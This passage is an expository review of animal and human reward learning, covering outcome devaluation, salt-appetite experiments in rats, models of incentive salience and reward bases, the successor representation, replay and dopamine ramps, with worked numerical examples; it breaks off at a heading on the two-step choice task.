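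Whether rats stay sensitive to a food's worth depends on more than the number of times they have pressed a lever. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats with a choice of actions for different foods stayed sensitive to the foods' worth even after long training. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats with long training on two levers stayed sensitive if food became available about every 90 seconds but not about every 15, though the faster schedule also gave them more food. In people, attempts to produce habits by long training have had inconsistent results. The experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used the other criterion, sensitivity to what an action causes. When pressing a key began to make the reward less likely, people with three days of practice cut back just as much as people with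 less practice.

### A hated cue that became attractive overnight

The rats in these experiments ate the food and fell ill, so they had some experience of its new value. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested a change in value that the rats had never experienced.

Researchers fitted twelve rats with a tube into the mouth to deliver liquids that a rat would not normally drink. One was a salt solution three times as salty as seawater. For eight seconds before each squirt of it, a metal lever stuck out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before each squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Touching a lever had no effect. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning, in which a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, as opposed to instrumental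 learning, in which the animal's action brings the outcome about. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings of each kind, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats one night with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it, grasped it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or keener on levers in general.

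Any cached value for the salt lever would have been based only on unpleasant experiences. A temporal-difference learner would have needed at least one pleasant taste of salt before the lever's value could begin to rise. The rats' later behaviour is equally hard to explain with cached values. Later on the test day, they tasted the salt again and licked their lips. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction and some of the old repulsion had returned, even though the rats had liked the solution the last time they tasted it.

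### Thirsty rats that didn't favour the drink

Dickinson and Balleine found almost the opposite when rats had to work for the outcome. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty, disconnected the lever and chain, and counted presses and pulls. The rats used both about equally, although a thirsty rat that knew what each action used to bring should have favoured the lever. Other rats had drunk the sugar-water while thirsty in earlier sessions, with no lever or chain in the cage, and they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Earlier sessions of drinking it while hungry made no difference. Rats seem to have to drink sugar-water while thirsty to discover that it is especially good in that state. Dickinson and Balleine call this discovery incentive learning.

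In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets. When the rats were no longer hungry, they pressed just as much, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. After long training, even rats with that experience kept pressing as much, which looks like a habit. But in further tests, this depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on how long they had practised pressing. Rats given more chances to eat the pellets while not hungry did press less. Some animals that seem to act out of habit may therefore still be looking ahead to the food, but with a firm memory of how good it is.

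Illness works in a similar way, according to experiments reviewed in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). After a single session in which sugar solution preceded illness, thirsty rats pressed less for the solution only if they had tasted it again and found it disgusting. Adams and Dickinson paired food with illness several times, so their rats could discover before the test that the food had become disgusting.

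However, hunger affected actions closer to the food without the rats needing this experience. In some of these cages, a rat that had pressed the lever then had to push open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. When the experimenters removed the flap, hunger directly affected lever pressing too. This may also explain why another psychologist, Robert Rescorla, found that rats pressed less for a food that had made them ill, even before they tasted it again. His rats didn't have to open a flap to reach the food.

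Because a flap may smell of food, Balleine and colleagues left it out of their own experiments. Sixteen thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or do so in the reverse order for half of them. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, some rats got the lithium injection immediately. The others got it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the solution. In extinction the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. When they received sugar solution again, they soon gave up both actions. In another experiment, tasting the solution again before the test reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

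People may have the same division. Dickinson once ate watermelon in Sicily, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

### Evaluating the taste of salt afresh

Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats in the salt experiment use a model. On their account, the rat has learned that the lever leads to a particular taste, and it stores this separately from how much it disliked the taste. When the lever appears, the rat recalls the taste, and its current bodily state determines how attractive that taste is. A cached value contains no separate record of the taste for the rat to re-evaluate.

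Ordinary planning also has trouble explaining this result. A rat that plans would follow its tree of consequences to the end and look up the value of very salty water, but all its memories of that water are unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge say that the tree would somehow need a new leaf, with a fresh value for the water. They suggest that a Pavlovian cue can prompt this new evaluation, while the system that plans actions may rely on remembered enjoyment and so need a new taste to update its memory. This fits the results from the thirsty rats well. It doesn't explain how the brain values a hated taste in a bodily state it has never been in, or why flap opening, which is also an action, changes so quickly.

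### Adjusting a stored value for the state of the body

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, keep the learned values and adjust them at the moment the cue appears. By incentive salience they mean the power of a cue to attract an animal. They add a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the body to the usual sum:

attraction = κ × r + γV(next)

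Here r is the learned reward that the cue immediately predicts, and V(next) is the stored value of whatever comes after that. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary value. Hunger might raise κ for food cues to 2, and a large meal might lower it to 0.2.

Multiplying a cue's learned value by κ can't make a disliked cue attractive, because κ is always positive. If the salt lever's learned value is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the product is −6.5, and the rat should avoid the lever even more strongly. For reversals of this kind, the model adds the logarithm of κ instead. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the lever's attraction becomes −1.3 + 1.6, or about 0.3. A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the ranking of the outcomes. If three strengths of salt solution were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying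 by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best, while adding the same amount to each would keep them in order.

The formula implies that κ changes the attraction of a cue only when reward immediately follows it. Suppose one cue comes before a second, and the second comes immediately before a reward worth 10. With γ at 0.9 and κ at 2, the second cue's attraction is 2 × 10 = 20. No reward immediately follows the earlier cue, so its attraction stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Zhang and colleagues tested this pattern with amphetamine, which they expected to raise κ. In the ventral pallidum, a region that carries signals about reward, the drug selectively strengthened the response to the second cue. They propose the model only for cues. If something similar applied to actions, a change in bodily state would alter the action next to the food but not the earlier one, as it did in Balleine's experiments.

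The model's weak point is that it doesn't explain how κ is matched to the right cues. Zhang and colleagues assume a separate κ for each appetite, which acts on the cues for its own reward, so a lack of salt raises the value of the salt lever and not that of the sugar lever. But a cached value doesn't record which reward it came from, so some other knowledge has to connect the lever with salt.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

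A simple way to supply the connection is to learn several values in parallel. In *Reward Bases* (2024), Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that the brain keeps one value function for food, another for water, another for salt, and so on. Each has its own prediction error, which follows the usual rule but counts only its own kind of reward:

error for salt = salt received + γ × salt value(next) − salt value(now)

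To choose, the animal multiplies each value by a weight, which is its current need for that kind of reward, and adds up the results. For example, suppose a squirt of either liquid counts as 10 units and γ is 0.9, so after training each lever has a value of 9 for its own liquid. Suppose also that the weight for intense salt is −1 in an ordinary rat and 1 in a salt-deficient rat, and that the weight for sugar is always 1.

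| | Salt lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|
| Stored salt value | 9 | 0 |
| Stored sugar value | 0 | 9 |
| Total in an ordinary rat | −9 | 9 |
| Total in a salt-deficient rat | 9 | 9 |

Only the weight changes overnight; the first two rows stay the same. This change turns the salt lever from something to avoid into something as attractive as the sugar lever, which is close to what Robinson and Berridge saw. If the weights never changed, the totals would be the same as those of an ordinary temporal-difference learner.

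The model implies that different dopamine neurons should respond most to different kinds of reward. This conflicts with the older view based on Schultz's monkeys, whose dopamine bursts did not distinguish apple from juice. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test the idea in individual neurons, with data from 19 neurons in a single monkey. Some of these neurons responded most to pictures that predicted banana and others to pictures that predicted juice. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small and the researchers call the test preliminary.

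The thirsty rats are harder to explain. Suppose the lever has a drink value of 9 and the chain a food value of 9, and thirst raises the weight on drink from 0.2 to 1 while lowering the weight on food from 1 to 0.2. The lever's total rises from 1.8 to 9 and the chain's falls from 9 to 1.8. In the basic model, the rats therefore switch to the lever immediately, but Dickinson and Balleine's rats did so only if they had previously drunk while thirsty. Adams and Dickinson's experiment is also hard to explain. Their rats turned against one food and not the other, so a single value for food wouldn't be enough. The brain would need a separate value for each food that might later make the animal ill.

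### How far ahead the innate circuits can see

Byrnes tries to explain the behaviour of both the salt-deficient rats and the thirsty rats using the assessors that score thoughts and the innate circuits that respond to those scores. On his account, a change in the body can alter behaviour through two pathways.

The slower pathway depends on learning. A rat's feeling of thirst is part of its current thought, so it is an input to the valence assessor. If the rat has drunk sugar-water while thirsty, the assessor has learned that the combination is very good. When the rat is later thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever and getting a drink, the assessor gives that thought a high score. In a rat without that experience, the assessor has not learned to treat the combination as special.

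The faster pathway needs no such experience. It works in the same way that nausea makes the idea of cake unappealing. One of the other assessors predicts salt whatever state the rat is in, and innate circuits respond to that prediction according to how much the body needs salt. Evolution built in this response, presumably because an animal could die before it learned by trial and error that salt is good when the body lacks it. The rat therefore still associates the lever with salt, but its innate response to that association has changed.

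Animals surely also have an innate rule that water is good when they are thirsty, so Byrnes has to explain why it didn't guide the rats' choice at the lever. He answers that these bodily predictions fade with delay, distraction and intervening steps. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. In the drink experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap, so it had already chosen by the time an innate circuit could respond to the coming drink.

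The flap experiments and Dickinson's watermelon fit this explanation well. Balleine and colleagues make a similar distinction between a Pavlovian process that governs actions close to the reward and a process based on remembered worth that governs more distant ones. Byrnes adds that this is because the innate circuits receive predictions only about the near future. It isn't clear how near. In the experiment with two actions, the rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, yet the illness affected the two actions differently. This suggests that an intervening step matters as well as the delay. Byrnes's explanation also has to account for older reports, mentioned by Robinson and Berridge, that salt-deficient rats press more on a lever previously paired with salt. The lever may have acted partly as a cue.

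### Dopamine after a large meal

If dopamine carries a textbook reward prediction error, a meal shouldn't reduce its response to a food cue until the animal has experienced the cue together with the now less valuable food. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Hungry rats learned that a five-second tone came before a food pellet. Partway through a session, the rats had half an hour with a large helping of either the pellets or their ordinary chow, or with no food. They then heard the tone three times without a pellet.

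After a meal of pellets, the tone triggered less dopamine release the first time it sounded. After a meal of chow, the drop was clear only from the second tone. The dopamine response to the pellets did not fall. When pellets followed the tone again, the response to the tone returned to its earlier level within two pairings, even though the rats had just eaten.

The immediate drop looks model-based, because the value of the tone changed before the rats had any new experience of what followed it. But if the rats were using a detailed model of the outcome, the two meals should have had different effects. Eating pellets reduces both hunger and the specific appetite for pellets, while eating chow reduces only hunger, yet the effects were similar overall. A single weight for all food, as in *Reward Bases*, would explain that similarity, but not why the response to the tone fell while the response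 to the pellets stayed the same. Both responses should have fallen if need scaled the dopamine signal, and neither should have if it didn't. Robke and colleagues suspect that the undiminished response to the pellets quickly retrained the response to the tone. But in an earlier experiment, the same group found that pellets released less dopamine in rats that had eaten before the session, so the response to pellets may depend on the timing of the meal.

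Brain scans of people also show a mix of the two kinds of learning. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023) taught 29 volunteers that certain pictures predicted a sweet or a salty snack on the left or the right of a screen. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Their pupils responded less to the pictures for that snack, but their eyes still moved to the side where it would appear. During learning, activity in part of the ventral striatum had followed reward prediction errors. That activity was now lower for the snack they were tired of, although a model-free signal should not have changed until the volunteers learned the snack's new value afresh.

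The evidence that dopamine causes the sudden attraction to salt is less clear. Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the salt deficiency together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and the region whose dopamine neurons supply it. They thought this circuit was the likely source of the attraction. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left salt appetite intact, even though the dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depended on the animals' need for it.

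### What the errors have to be about

*Reward Bases* is a theory of reward prediction throughout. It sorts rewards by kind before learning about them, and adds a measure of current need. Zhang and colleagues also start from a learned reward value, but they need something else to direct each appetite to its own cues. In Byrnes's faster pathway, the rat learns from prediction errors about salt, which would train the assessor equally well if salt were neither good nor bad. Reward comes in only when the innate circuits respond. Dayan and Berridge go furthest from reward prediction, since their rat learns which taste follows which lever, and the value of the taste is worked out on the spot.

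None of these ways of revaluing a cue is enough to explain why Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for a food that had made them ill. Reward prediction errors can explain how eating the food again gave it a low value. But this happened away from the lever, and pressing had never led to anything unpleasant. For the food's low value to affect their pressing, the rats had to know that pressing brought this food and not the other one, and use that knowledge when deciding whether to press.

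## Finding a new route when a maze or its rewards change

Adams and Dickinson's rats only had to know what one lever press would bring. In a maze, food can be many turns away, and an experimenter can change either the route or the reward. The American psychologist Edward Tolman ran both kinds of experiment with rats, and the results became early evidence that animals do more than repeat whatever has brought them reward.

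### Tolman's two tests

In a latent learning experiment, a rat first explores an empty maze. The experimenter then puts food in one place and tests whether the rat, once it knows about the food, takes a short route there from the start. In a detour experiment, the experimenter blocks a rat's favourite route to the food. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated both tests on grids of squares in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. After learning about the new reward or the barrier, a simulated agent must immediately choose the best route from the start.

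A learner that only caches values fails both tests. While the maze is empty, all rewards and stored values are 0, so every prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the values stay the same however long the agent explores. In the detour test, the agent starts along the old route and, like the model-free driver, has to reach the barrier before it can adjust.

Faster learning wouldn't help the agent, because it fails on its first choice after the change. Russek and colleagues stress that the agent differs from a planner in kind, not in speed. Animals sometimes fail such tests, but they pass too often to be relying on cached values alone.

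People can cope with repeated changes to a maze. In *Neural correlates of forward planning in a spatial decision task in humans*, Simon and Daw (2011) scanned volunteers' brains as they found their way through a maze whose layout kept changing, so a favourite route soon stopped being the best one. They compared the volunteers' choices and brain activity with the values computed by a simulated temporal-difference learner and a simulated planner on the same task. The planner's values better matched both the choices and the value signals in the striatum, the region that researchers most often link with temporal-difference learning. Activity in the medial temporal lobe and the frontal cortex correlated with quantities that the planner calculates in order to reach a value.

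A planning model can fit people's choices better without showing when they plan. *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* reports some evidence on this from 24 people navigating a network of streets. At detours, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex increased with the number of onward paths to consider. This relation was absent at ordinary junctions, where the volunteers said afterwards that they had often decided before they arrived. It was also absent on control routes, where they were following instructions. People seem to start searching when the expected route fails.

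### Storing visits apart from rewards

An agent can pass the latent learning test without searching, if it stores the right thing while the maze is still empty. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, does this by splitting each value into two parts:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

Here M(s,s′) is how many times the agent can expect to visit place s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward at s′, and the sum runs over every place in the maze. Exploring an empty maze gives the agent a useful M even though every R is 0. When food appears in the far corner, the agent changes one entry in R, and the values of all the places that lead there change too. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. M depends on how the agent moved as well as on the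 maze, so two rats that explored the same maze differently would store different predictions.

The agent can learn M with a rule of the same form as the one for reward, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out. A visit takes the place of a reward:

error for s′ = (1 if the agent is at s′ now, otherwise 0) + γM(next,s′) − M(now,s′)

Every step produces one such error for each place the agent might later visit, and none of these errors depends on whether the place is rewarding.

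Some evidence suggests that dopamine signals errors of this kind as well as reward errors. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, researchers recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum while animals learned that one neutral cue followed another. The signal behaved like a prediction error, and the same sites later showed ordinary reward errors. It isn't clear how much this signal could help train M, which needs a separate error for every place.

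The successor representation would also help explain why two neighbouring parts of the rat's striatum affect behaviour differently. Both receive dopamine and belong to loops with similar wiring, but damage to one stops the animal from adjusting when food loses its value, while damage to the other keeps it flexible even after long training. Russek and colleagues suggest that the two loops may run much the same learning process on different inputs. If one loop receives predictions about future visits, temporal-difference learning can produce behaviour that looks model-based.

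### A change that stored predictions miss

Suppose someone learns two short paths. Start 1 leads to middle 1 and then to end A, which is worth 10. Start 2 leads to middle 2 and then to end B, which is worth 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learner at start 1 predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 discounted visits to A and none to B, so the value of start 1 is 8.1. At start 2, the learner predicts 0.81 discounted visits to B, so the value of start 2 is 0.81.

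Now the two ends swap rewards, and the person finds this out on trips that begin at the middles. R becomes 1 for A and 10 for B. The next time the person considers the two starts, they value start 1 at 0.81 and start 2 at 8.1. They correctly choose start 2 right away, even though they haven't been back to either start since the swap.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay where they are, but middle 1 now leads to B and middle 2 to A. The person again makes trips only from the middles. Prediction errors on those trips correct the predictions for the middles. But the prediction for start 1 is still 0.81 visits to A, because it can be corrected only when the person leaves from start 1 again. The person therefore chooses start 1, which now leads to the end worth 1.

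| What has changed | Cached values | Successor representation | Planning with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| The ends swapped rewards | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |
| The middles swapped ends | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

Each cell gives the values of start 1 and start 2, in that order, before the person returns to either. A detour is the kind of change shown in the last row, because an agent at the start still predicts that it will pass through the blocked square. An agent that relies only on the successor representation passes Tolman's first test but fails the second.

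*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how psychologists tested this example on people. Volunteers first see two three-picture sequences, each followed by a different reward. Next, the sequences start from the second picture, with either the rewards or the last pictures swapped. The volunteers then say which of the first pictures they would rather start from.

Fifty-eight people played twenty games like this and rated their preferences on a sliding scale. Their preferences changed a lot after both kinds of swap and hardly at all in control games where nothing had changed. They changed more after the rewards were swapped than after the pictures were (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). People also took longer to answer after the pictures were swapped.

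Cached values would have left preferences unchanged in both cases. A planner would have changed them equally, and so would any blend of cached values and planning, since blending shrinks both effects by the same amount. The successor representation alone doesn't fit either, because people partly adjusted when the pictures swapped. A mixture of stored predictions and planning fits best. It would also explain the slow answers, if people plan more when their stored predictions are out of date.

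But people may plan and learn what leads to what more slowly than they learn what things are worth. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated planner of this sort, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. To distinguish this planner from the successor representation, an experimenter needs a case in which stored predictions fail even though only a reward has changed.

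Stored predictions of future visits can lead to the wrong choice even when only a reward changes. Suppose start 1 leads to an end worth 10, as before. Start 2 leads to a middle with two doors, one to an end worth 5 and one to an end worth nothing, so the person always takes the first door. Then the worthless end becomes worth 20, and the person discovers this at the middle and switches doors. Start 2 should now be worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. But its stored prediction was formed when the person always took the first door, so it includes no visits to the improved end. Start 2 is therefore still valued at 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, below start 1 at 8.1. A planner would choose correctly even if it learned transitions slowly, because no transitions changed. People also have difficulty here, according to Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for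 addiction*.

Shimomura and colleagues use a more extreme case of outdated prediction to suggest why an after-work beer can be so hard to give up. In their model, ten steps lead to the beer, and the brain stores only how close each step is to it, assuming that the person never resists. Once the person starts to resist, that assumption is false, but the stored closeness can no longer update. The beer then produces a large positive prediction error every time the person gives in, whereas an ordinary learner would soon come to expect the beer and have no error. So far, this has been shown only in simulations.

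### Looking for a different painting each time

An agent with a good M can represent a new goal by changing only R. It can set R to 1 for the place it wants to reach and 0 everywhere else, and the formula gives the value of every place for reaching that goal.

Wientjes and Holroyd (2024), in *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, tested people on a task with changing goals. Volunteers acted as guides in a virtual museum and had to find whichever painting a visitor requested. The museum had fifteen rooms in three wings, but the volunteers weren't told about the wings or shown a floor plan. Two keys moved them between rooms, partly at random, though each key tended to take them around the wings in one direction. The researchers analysed data from 120 people.

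The successor representation best accounted for how quickly people responded. Their choices better fitted a different model, which had information about which wing held the painting and repeatedly chose the key that led towards it. Response times and choices may be connected, because people whose response times reflected the wings more strongly also chose more by wing, earned more and later rebuilt the museum more accurately from memory. This correlation doesn't show whether people learned the wings by predicting visits or made better predictions because they had already noticed the wings.

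### Repairing predictions by replaying old steps

A person can correct an out-of-date prediction at start 1 without going back there. They can remember going from start 1 to middle 1, and they know that middle 1 now leads to B. Replaying the remembered step produces the missing prediction error. Richard Sutton built this idea into Dyna, the technique in which a model helps train a model-free system. Between real steps, the program picks a past or imagined step, with its starting place, action, reward and next place, and learns from it as if it had just happened.

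With a learning rate of 0.5, one replay of the step from start 1 moves its prediction halfway from A to B, to 0.405 visits to each, which gives start 1 a value of 4.46. One replay of the step from start 2 brings start 2 to the same value. After a second replay of each, start 1 is worth 2.63 and start 2 is worth 6.28, so the person now makes the right choice. The same replays would have changed nothing if they had come before the person discovered where the middles now lead.

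Russek and colleagues propose two ways to fix the successor representation. In one, the agent learns what each single step leads to and recomputes M when it has to choose. In the other, it corrects M offline by replay. To solve the example with two doors, the agent must also assume during replay that it will take the best door from now on, not its usual one. With these additions, they argue, a system built around temporal-difference learning can account for the full range of flexible behaviour that researchers have attributed to planning.

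Replay can also correct ordinary cached values, and with enough of it, Dyna's values come close to a planner's. We can therefore conclude less from a rat that takes the right detour at the first attempt. The rat may have looked ahead at the junction, or it may have updated its values earlier by replaying remembered steps one at a time, and then looked up the stored value. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* argues that people do some of their planning in advance. In either case the agent needs to know what leads to what, from a model or from stored memories, and prediction errors turn that knowledge into values.

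### Dopamine that climbs on the way to a known reward

According to the reward prediction error hypothesis, dopamine should stay at its baseline on a familiar route. Suppose the last four places before the food have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Each value is 0.9 times the next, so with a discount factor of 0.9, every error is zero. Yet when animals travel towards a reward they know about, dopamine in the ventral striatum often rises for several seconds until they are nearly there, a pattern called a ramp. Ramps are awkward for the hypothesis, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) still ranks among the most influential ideas in neuroscience.

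The ramp may be the value itself, which rises from 7.29 to 10. This signal could motivate an animal more as it gets closer. Alternatively, the ramp may be a prediction error that for some reason never goes away. An ordinary run down a corridor can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a rise.

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to separate them in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*. Mice with their heads held still watched a corridor move past at a steady speed and got a drop of water near the end. On some trials the scene jumped forward, stopped or changed speed.

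| Change to the scene | If dopamine signals value | If dopamine signals an error | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short jump to the same place | Same lasting rise after both | Brief burst, bigger after the long jump | Brief bursts, bigger after the long jump |
| Pause of five seconds | Level holds | Level falls to baseline | Fell to baseline |
| Double speed | Usual peak | Higher peak | Higher peak |

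In the 11 mice in the first test, the burst was 2.25 times as high as the peak of the normal ramp after a long jump and 1.35 times as high after a short one. Value can't explain this, since the mice landed about 70 per cent of the way along and that place can't be worth more than the end. The pause is weaker evidence because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a mouse might decide that a frozen scene means no water, and then value would fall too.

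Mice showed the same kind of ramp when a black bar slid down a screen towards the point where water arrived, so neither running nor seeing a corridor was necessary. Jumps of the bar produced bursts. These responses seem to depend on a cue that keeps showing how close the reward is.

Jumps of equal length had a bigger effect nearer the goal, so value must rise more and more steeply along the corridor. If it rises steeply enough, the prediction errors form a ramp. For example, stored values of 2, 3, 5 and 8 give errors of 0.7, 1.5 and 2.2 when γ is 0.9. But ordinary learning would remove these errors by raising the earlier values, so anyone who thinks the ramp is a prediction error has to explain why that learning doesn't finish.

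### Why learning might not finish

The brain may gradually forget the values it has stored. If each value fades by 5 per cent between visits and the learning rate is 0.5, restoring it takes a prediction error of about a tenth of the value on each visit. That is 1 for a place worth 10 and 0.5 for a place worth 5, so the error rises towards the goal, where places are worth more.

A second possibility is that the animal is always slightly unsure which place it will reach next. Say three neighbouring places are worth 4, 6 and 9, and the animal is heading for the middle one. If all three seem equally likely, it expects their average, 6.33. On arrival it sees that it is in the middle place, which is worth 6. Without a correction, the extra 0.33 would inflate the values of earlier places. On this account, the learning rule corrects for the excess, so the stored values stay accurate even though the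 error stays above zero. The excess is larger where values are larger, so this error climbs too.

Experimenters tested the account by gradually darkening a virtual corridor as mice approached the reward. Dopamine rose faster than usual at first and then dropped below its usual level, as the account predicts. But the account needs the animal to be less sure of the place ahead than of the place it is leaving. Recent experiments stimulating the striatum suggest that the brain compares each value with a delayed copy of the same signal, and that copy would be just as uncertain as the original.

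Kim and colleagues also use uncertainty to explain why animals that just wait for a reward after a tone don't usually show ramps. An animal's sense of elapsed time gets vaguer as it waits, and this may flatten its values near the reward. In the corridor, it can always see how far it has come.

*Tamping Ramping* adds the possibility that the animal doesn't know when it will act. The prediction error would then come in a burst just before each action, when its timing is settled, which could explain some of the rises in dopamine that researchers see before a response. The paper also considers whether dopamine directly helps make the decision, or follows something like the average rate of reward.

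### Rats that apply news from one path to another

Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023), in *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, studied dopamine ramps in a maze much closer to Tolman's. Ten rats ran between three drinking ports at the corners of a triangular maze of 49 hexagons. In most sessions, the ports gave a reward on 90, 50 or 10 per cent of visits. After every 50 to 70 trips, the researchers either changed these chances or moved a barrier. The rats came to favour ports that gave rewards more often and routes that had become shorter.

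Dopamine ramped up on the way to a port in nine of the ten rats. The ramp was higher if that port had given a reward on the last visit, but rewards at the other ports did not have this effect. Krausz and colleagues found two kinds of learning in how the ramp changed from trip to trip.

One was the backward spread of value from the lever example. After a single reward in a run of unrewarded trips, dopamine rose near the port. On later trips along the same path, the rise appeared further and further back. Researchers had assumed for decades that dopamine signals would show this, but had found little evidence of it.

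The other kind raised or lowered the whole ramp at once. Some model-free learners can do that by keeping a trace of the places they have just passed through and updating the values of all of them when the reward comes. But a trace covers only the path the rat took. In this maze, a reward at a port also raised dopamine on the next trip there when the rat took a different path, even in the stretches that the two paths didn't share. The rats' choices followed the same pattern. To apply what it learned on one path to the other, a rat has to know that both end at the same port.

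Krausz and colleagues can't say when the rats worked this out. The rats may have done it just after the reward, when cells in the hippocampus that represent particular places often fire in the order of a recent route, and sometimes in the order of a route the rat didn't take. This would be similar to replay in Dyna. The same cells also fire in sequences that represent places ahead of a moving rat, so the rats may have worked it out by looking ahead as they ran.

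When a rat discovered that a barrier had been removed, dopamine surged about as much as it did for a reward, even though the rat hadn't received one. Discovering a newly blocked path had much less effect, or none. The surge therefore wasn't a response to every change in the maze's layout, and the researchers think it may reflect the value of a new opening to explore.

Krausz and colleagues consider value the simplest explanation of the ramps. But their experiment was not designed to test the alternatives, and in an ordinary run both value and its rate of change increase towards the port. Kim and colleagues' jumps are a better test of what the signal is, though the maze gives better evidence of what the brain uses to compute it. The two groups also differ over where ramps come from. Krausz and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which dopamine release ramped up but the cells' firing did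 not. Kim and colleagues found that the firing of 19 dopamine cells rose by an average of about 1.9 spikes a second before the reward, although some cells slowed down.

### Planned values as a teacher for cached ones

Both sets of results would make sense if the ramp were an error that planning helps to produce. Suppose the brain can work out values from a map long before its cached values have caught up. It could then use the planned values to train the cached ones:

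error = r + γ × (average of planned and cached value of next) − cached value of now

The planned value appears only in the target that the brain learns towards, because the error corrects the cached value and so must measure how wrong that value alone was. Early in training the cached values are all 0. If the planned values of the next three places are 8.1, 9 and 10, the errors on entering them ramp up from 3.65 to 4.05 to 4.5. Once the cached values match the planned ones, the errors return to zero.

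On this account, ramps should appear after very few visits to a new place, because a map and one reward are enough to plan with. They should grow or shrink everywhere as soon as a port delivers or withholds a reward, whichever path the rat took to reach it. On a stable route, they should fade slowly, long after the animal's behaviour has stopped improving. Mice running back and forth on a simple track have shown both the quick start and the slow fade, and their ramps came back when the experimenters swapped the rewards at the two ends. Simulations with this rule also reproduce the bursts after jumps and the effect of speed. To reproduce the pause, however, the programmers had to switch off the planner's contribution by hand while the scene stood still.

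*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reports a ramp that grew steeper with learning instead of fading, and notes that ramps tend to last in tasks where the animal has no clear landmarks and must keep working out where it is. They fade in tasks where a cue comes to predict the reward with certainty. The planning account could explain the lasting ramps if cached values never fully catch up without landmarks, but that would need testing.

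### Does the error track progress towards a goal?

In Kim and colleagues' corridor experiment, the signal behaved much as a measure of progress should. It was higher when the mouse approached the reward faster, jumped when the reward was suddenly closer, and fell when the approach stopped. This supports the ratchet in Byrnes's 2021 account, which seemed to stop working for people who plan reliably. Animals on a route they know well evidently do get positive prediction errors, at least for a time and when they can tell how close they are to the reward.

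Progress still has to be along some route, and the prediction error doesn't supply that route. Krausz and colleagues' rats had to know the maze before a reward at the end of one path could change the signal on another.

The pause is a problem for the ratchet, however, because a plan sometimes has to last through periods without progress. Someone who has ordered a cake for Friday makes no progress on Tuesday or Wednesday, so an error that tracks progress would give them no reason to keep the plan in mind. Byrnes's later version, in which a thought can last because its valence is high, would allow the plan to last until Friday. But it needs a signal that stays level while nothing is happening, and dopamine did not stay level during the pause in the corridor.

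## The two-step choice task and networks that learn to solve it

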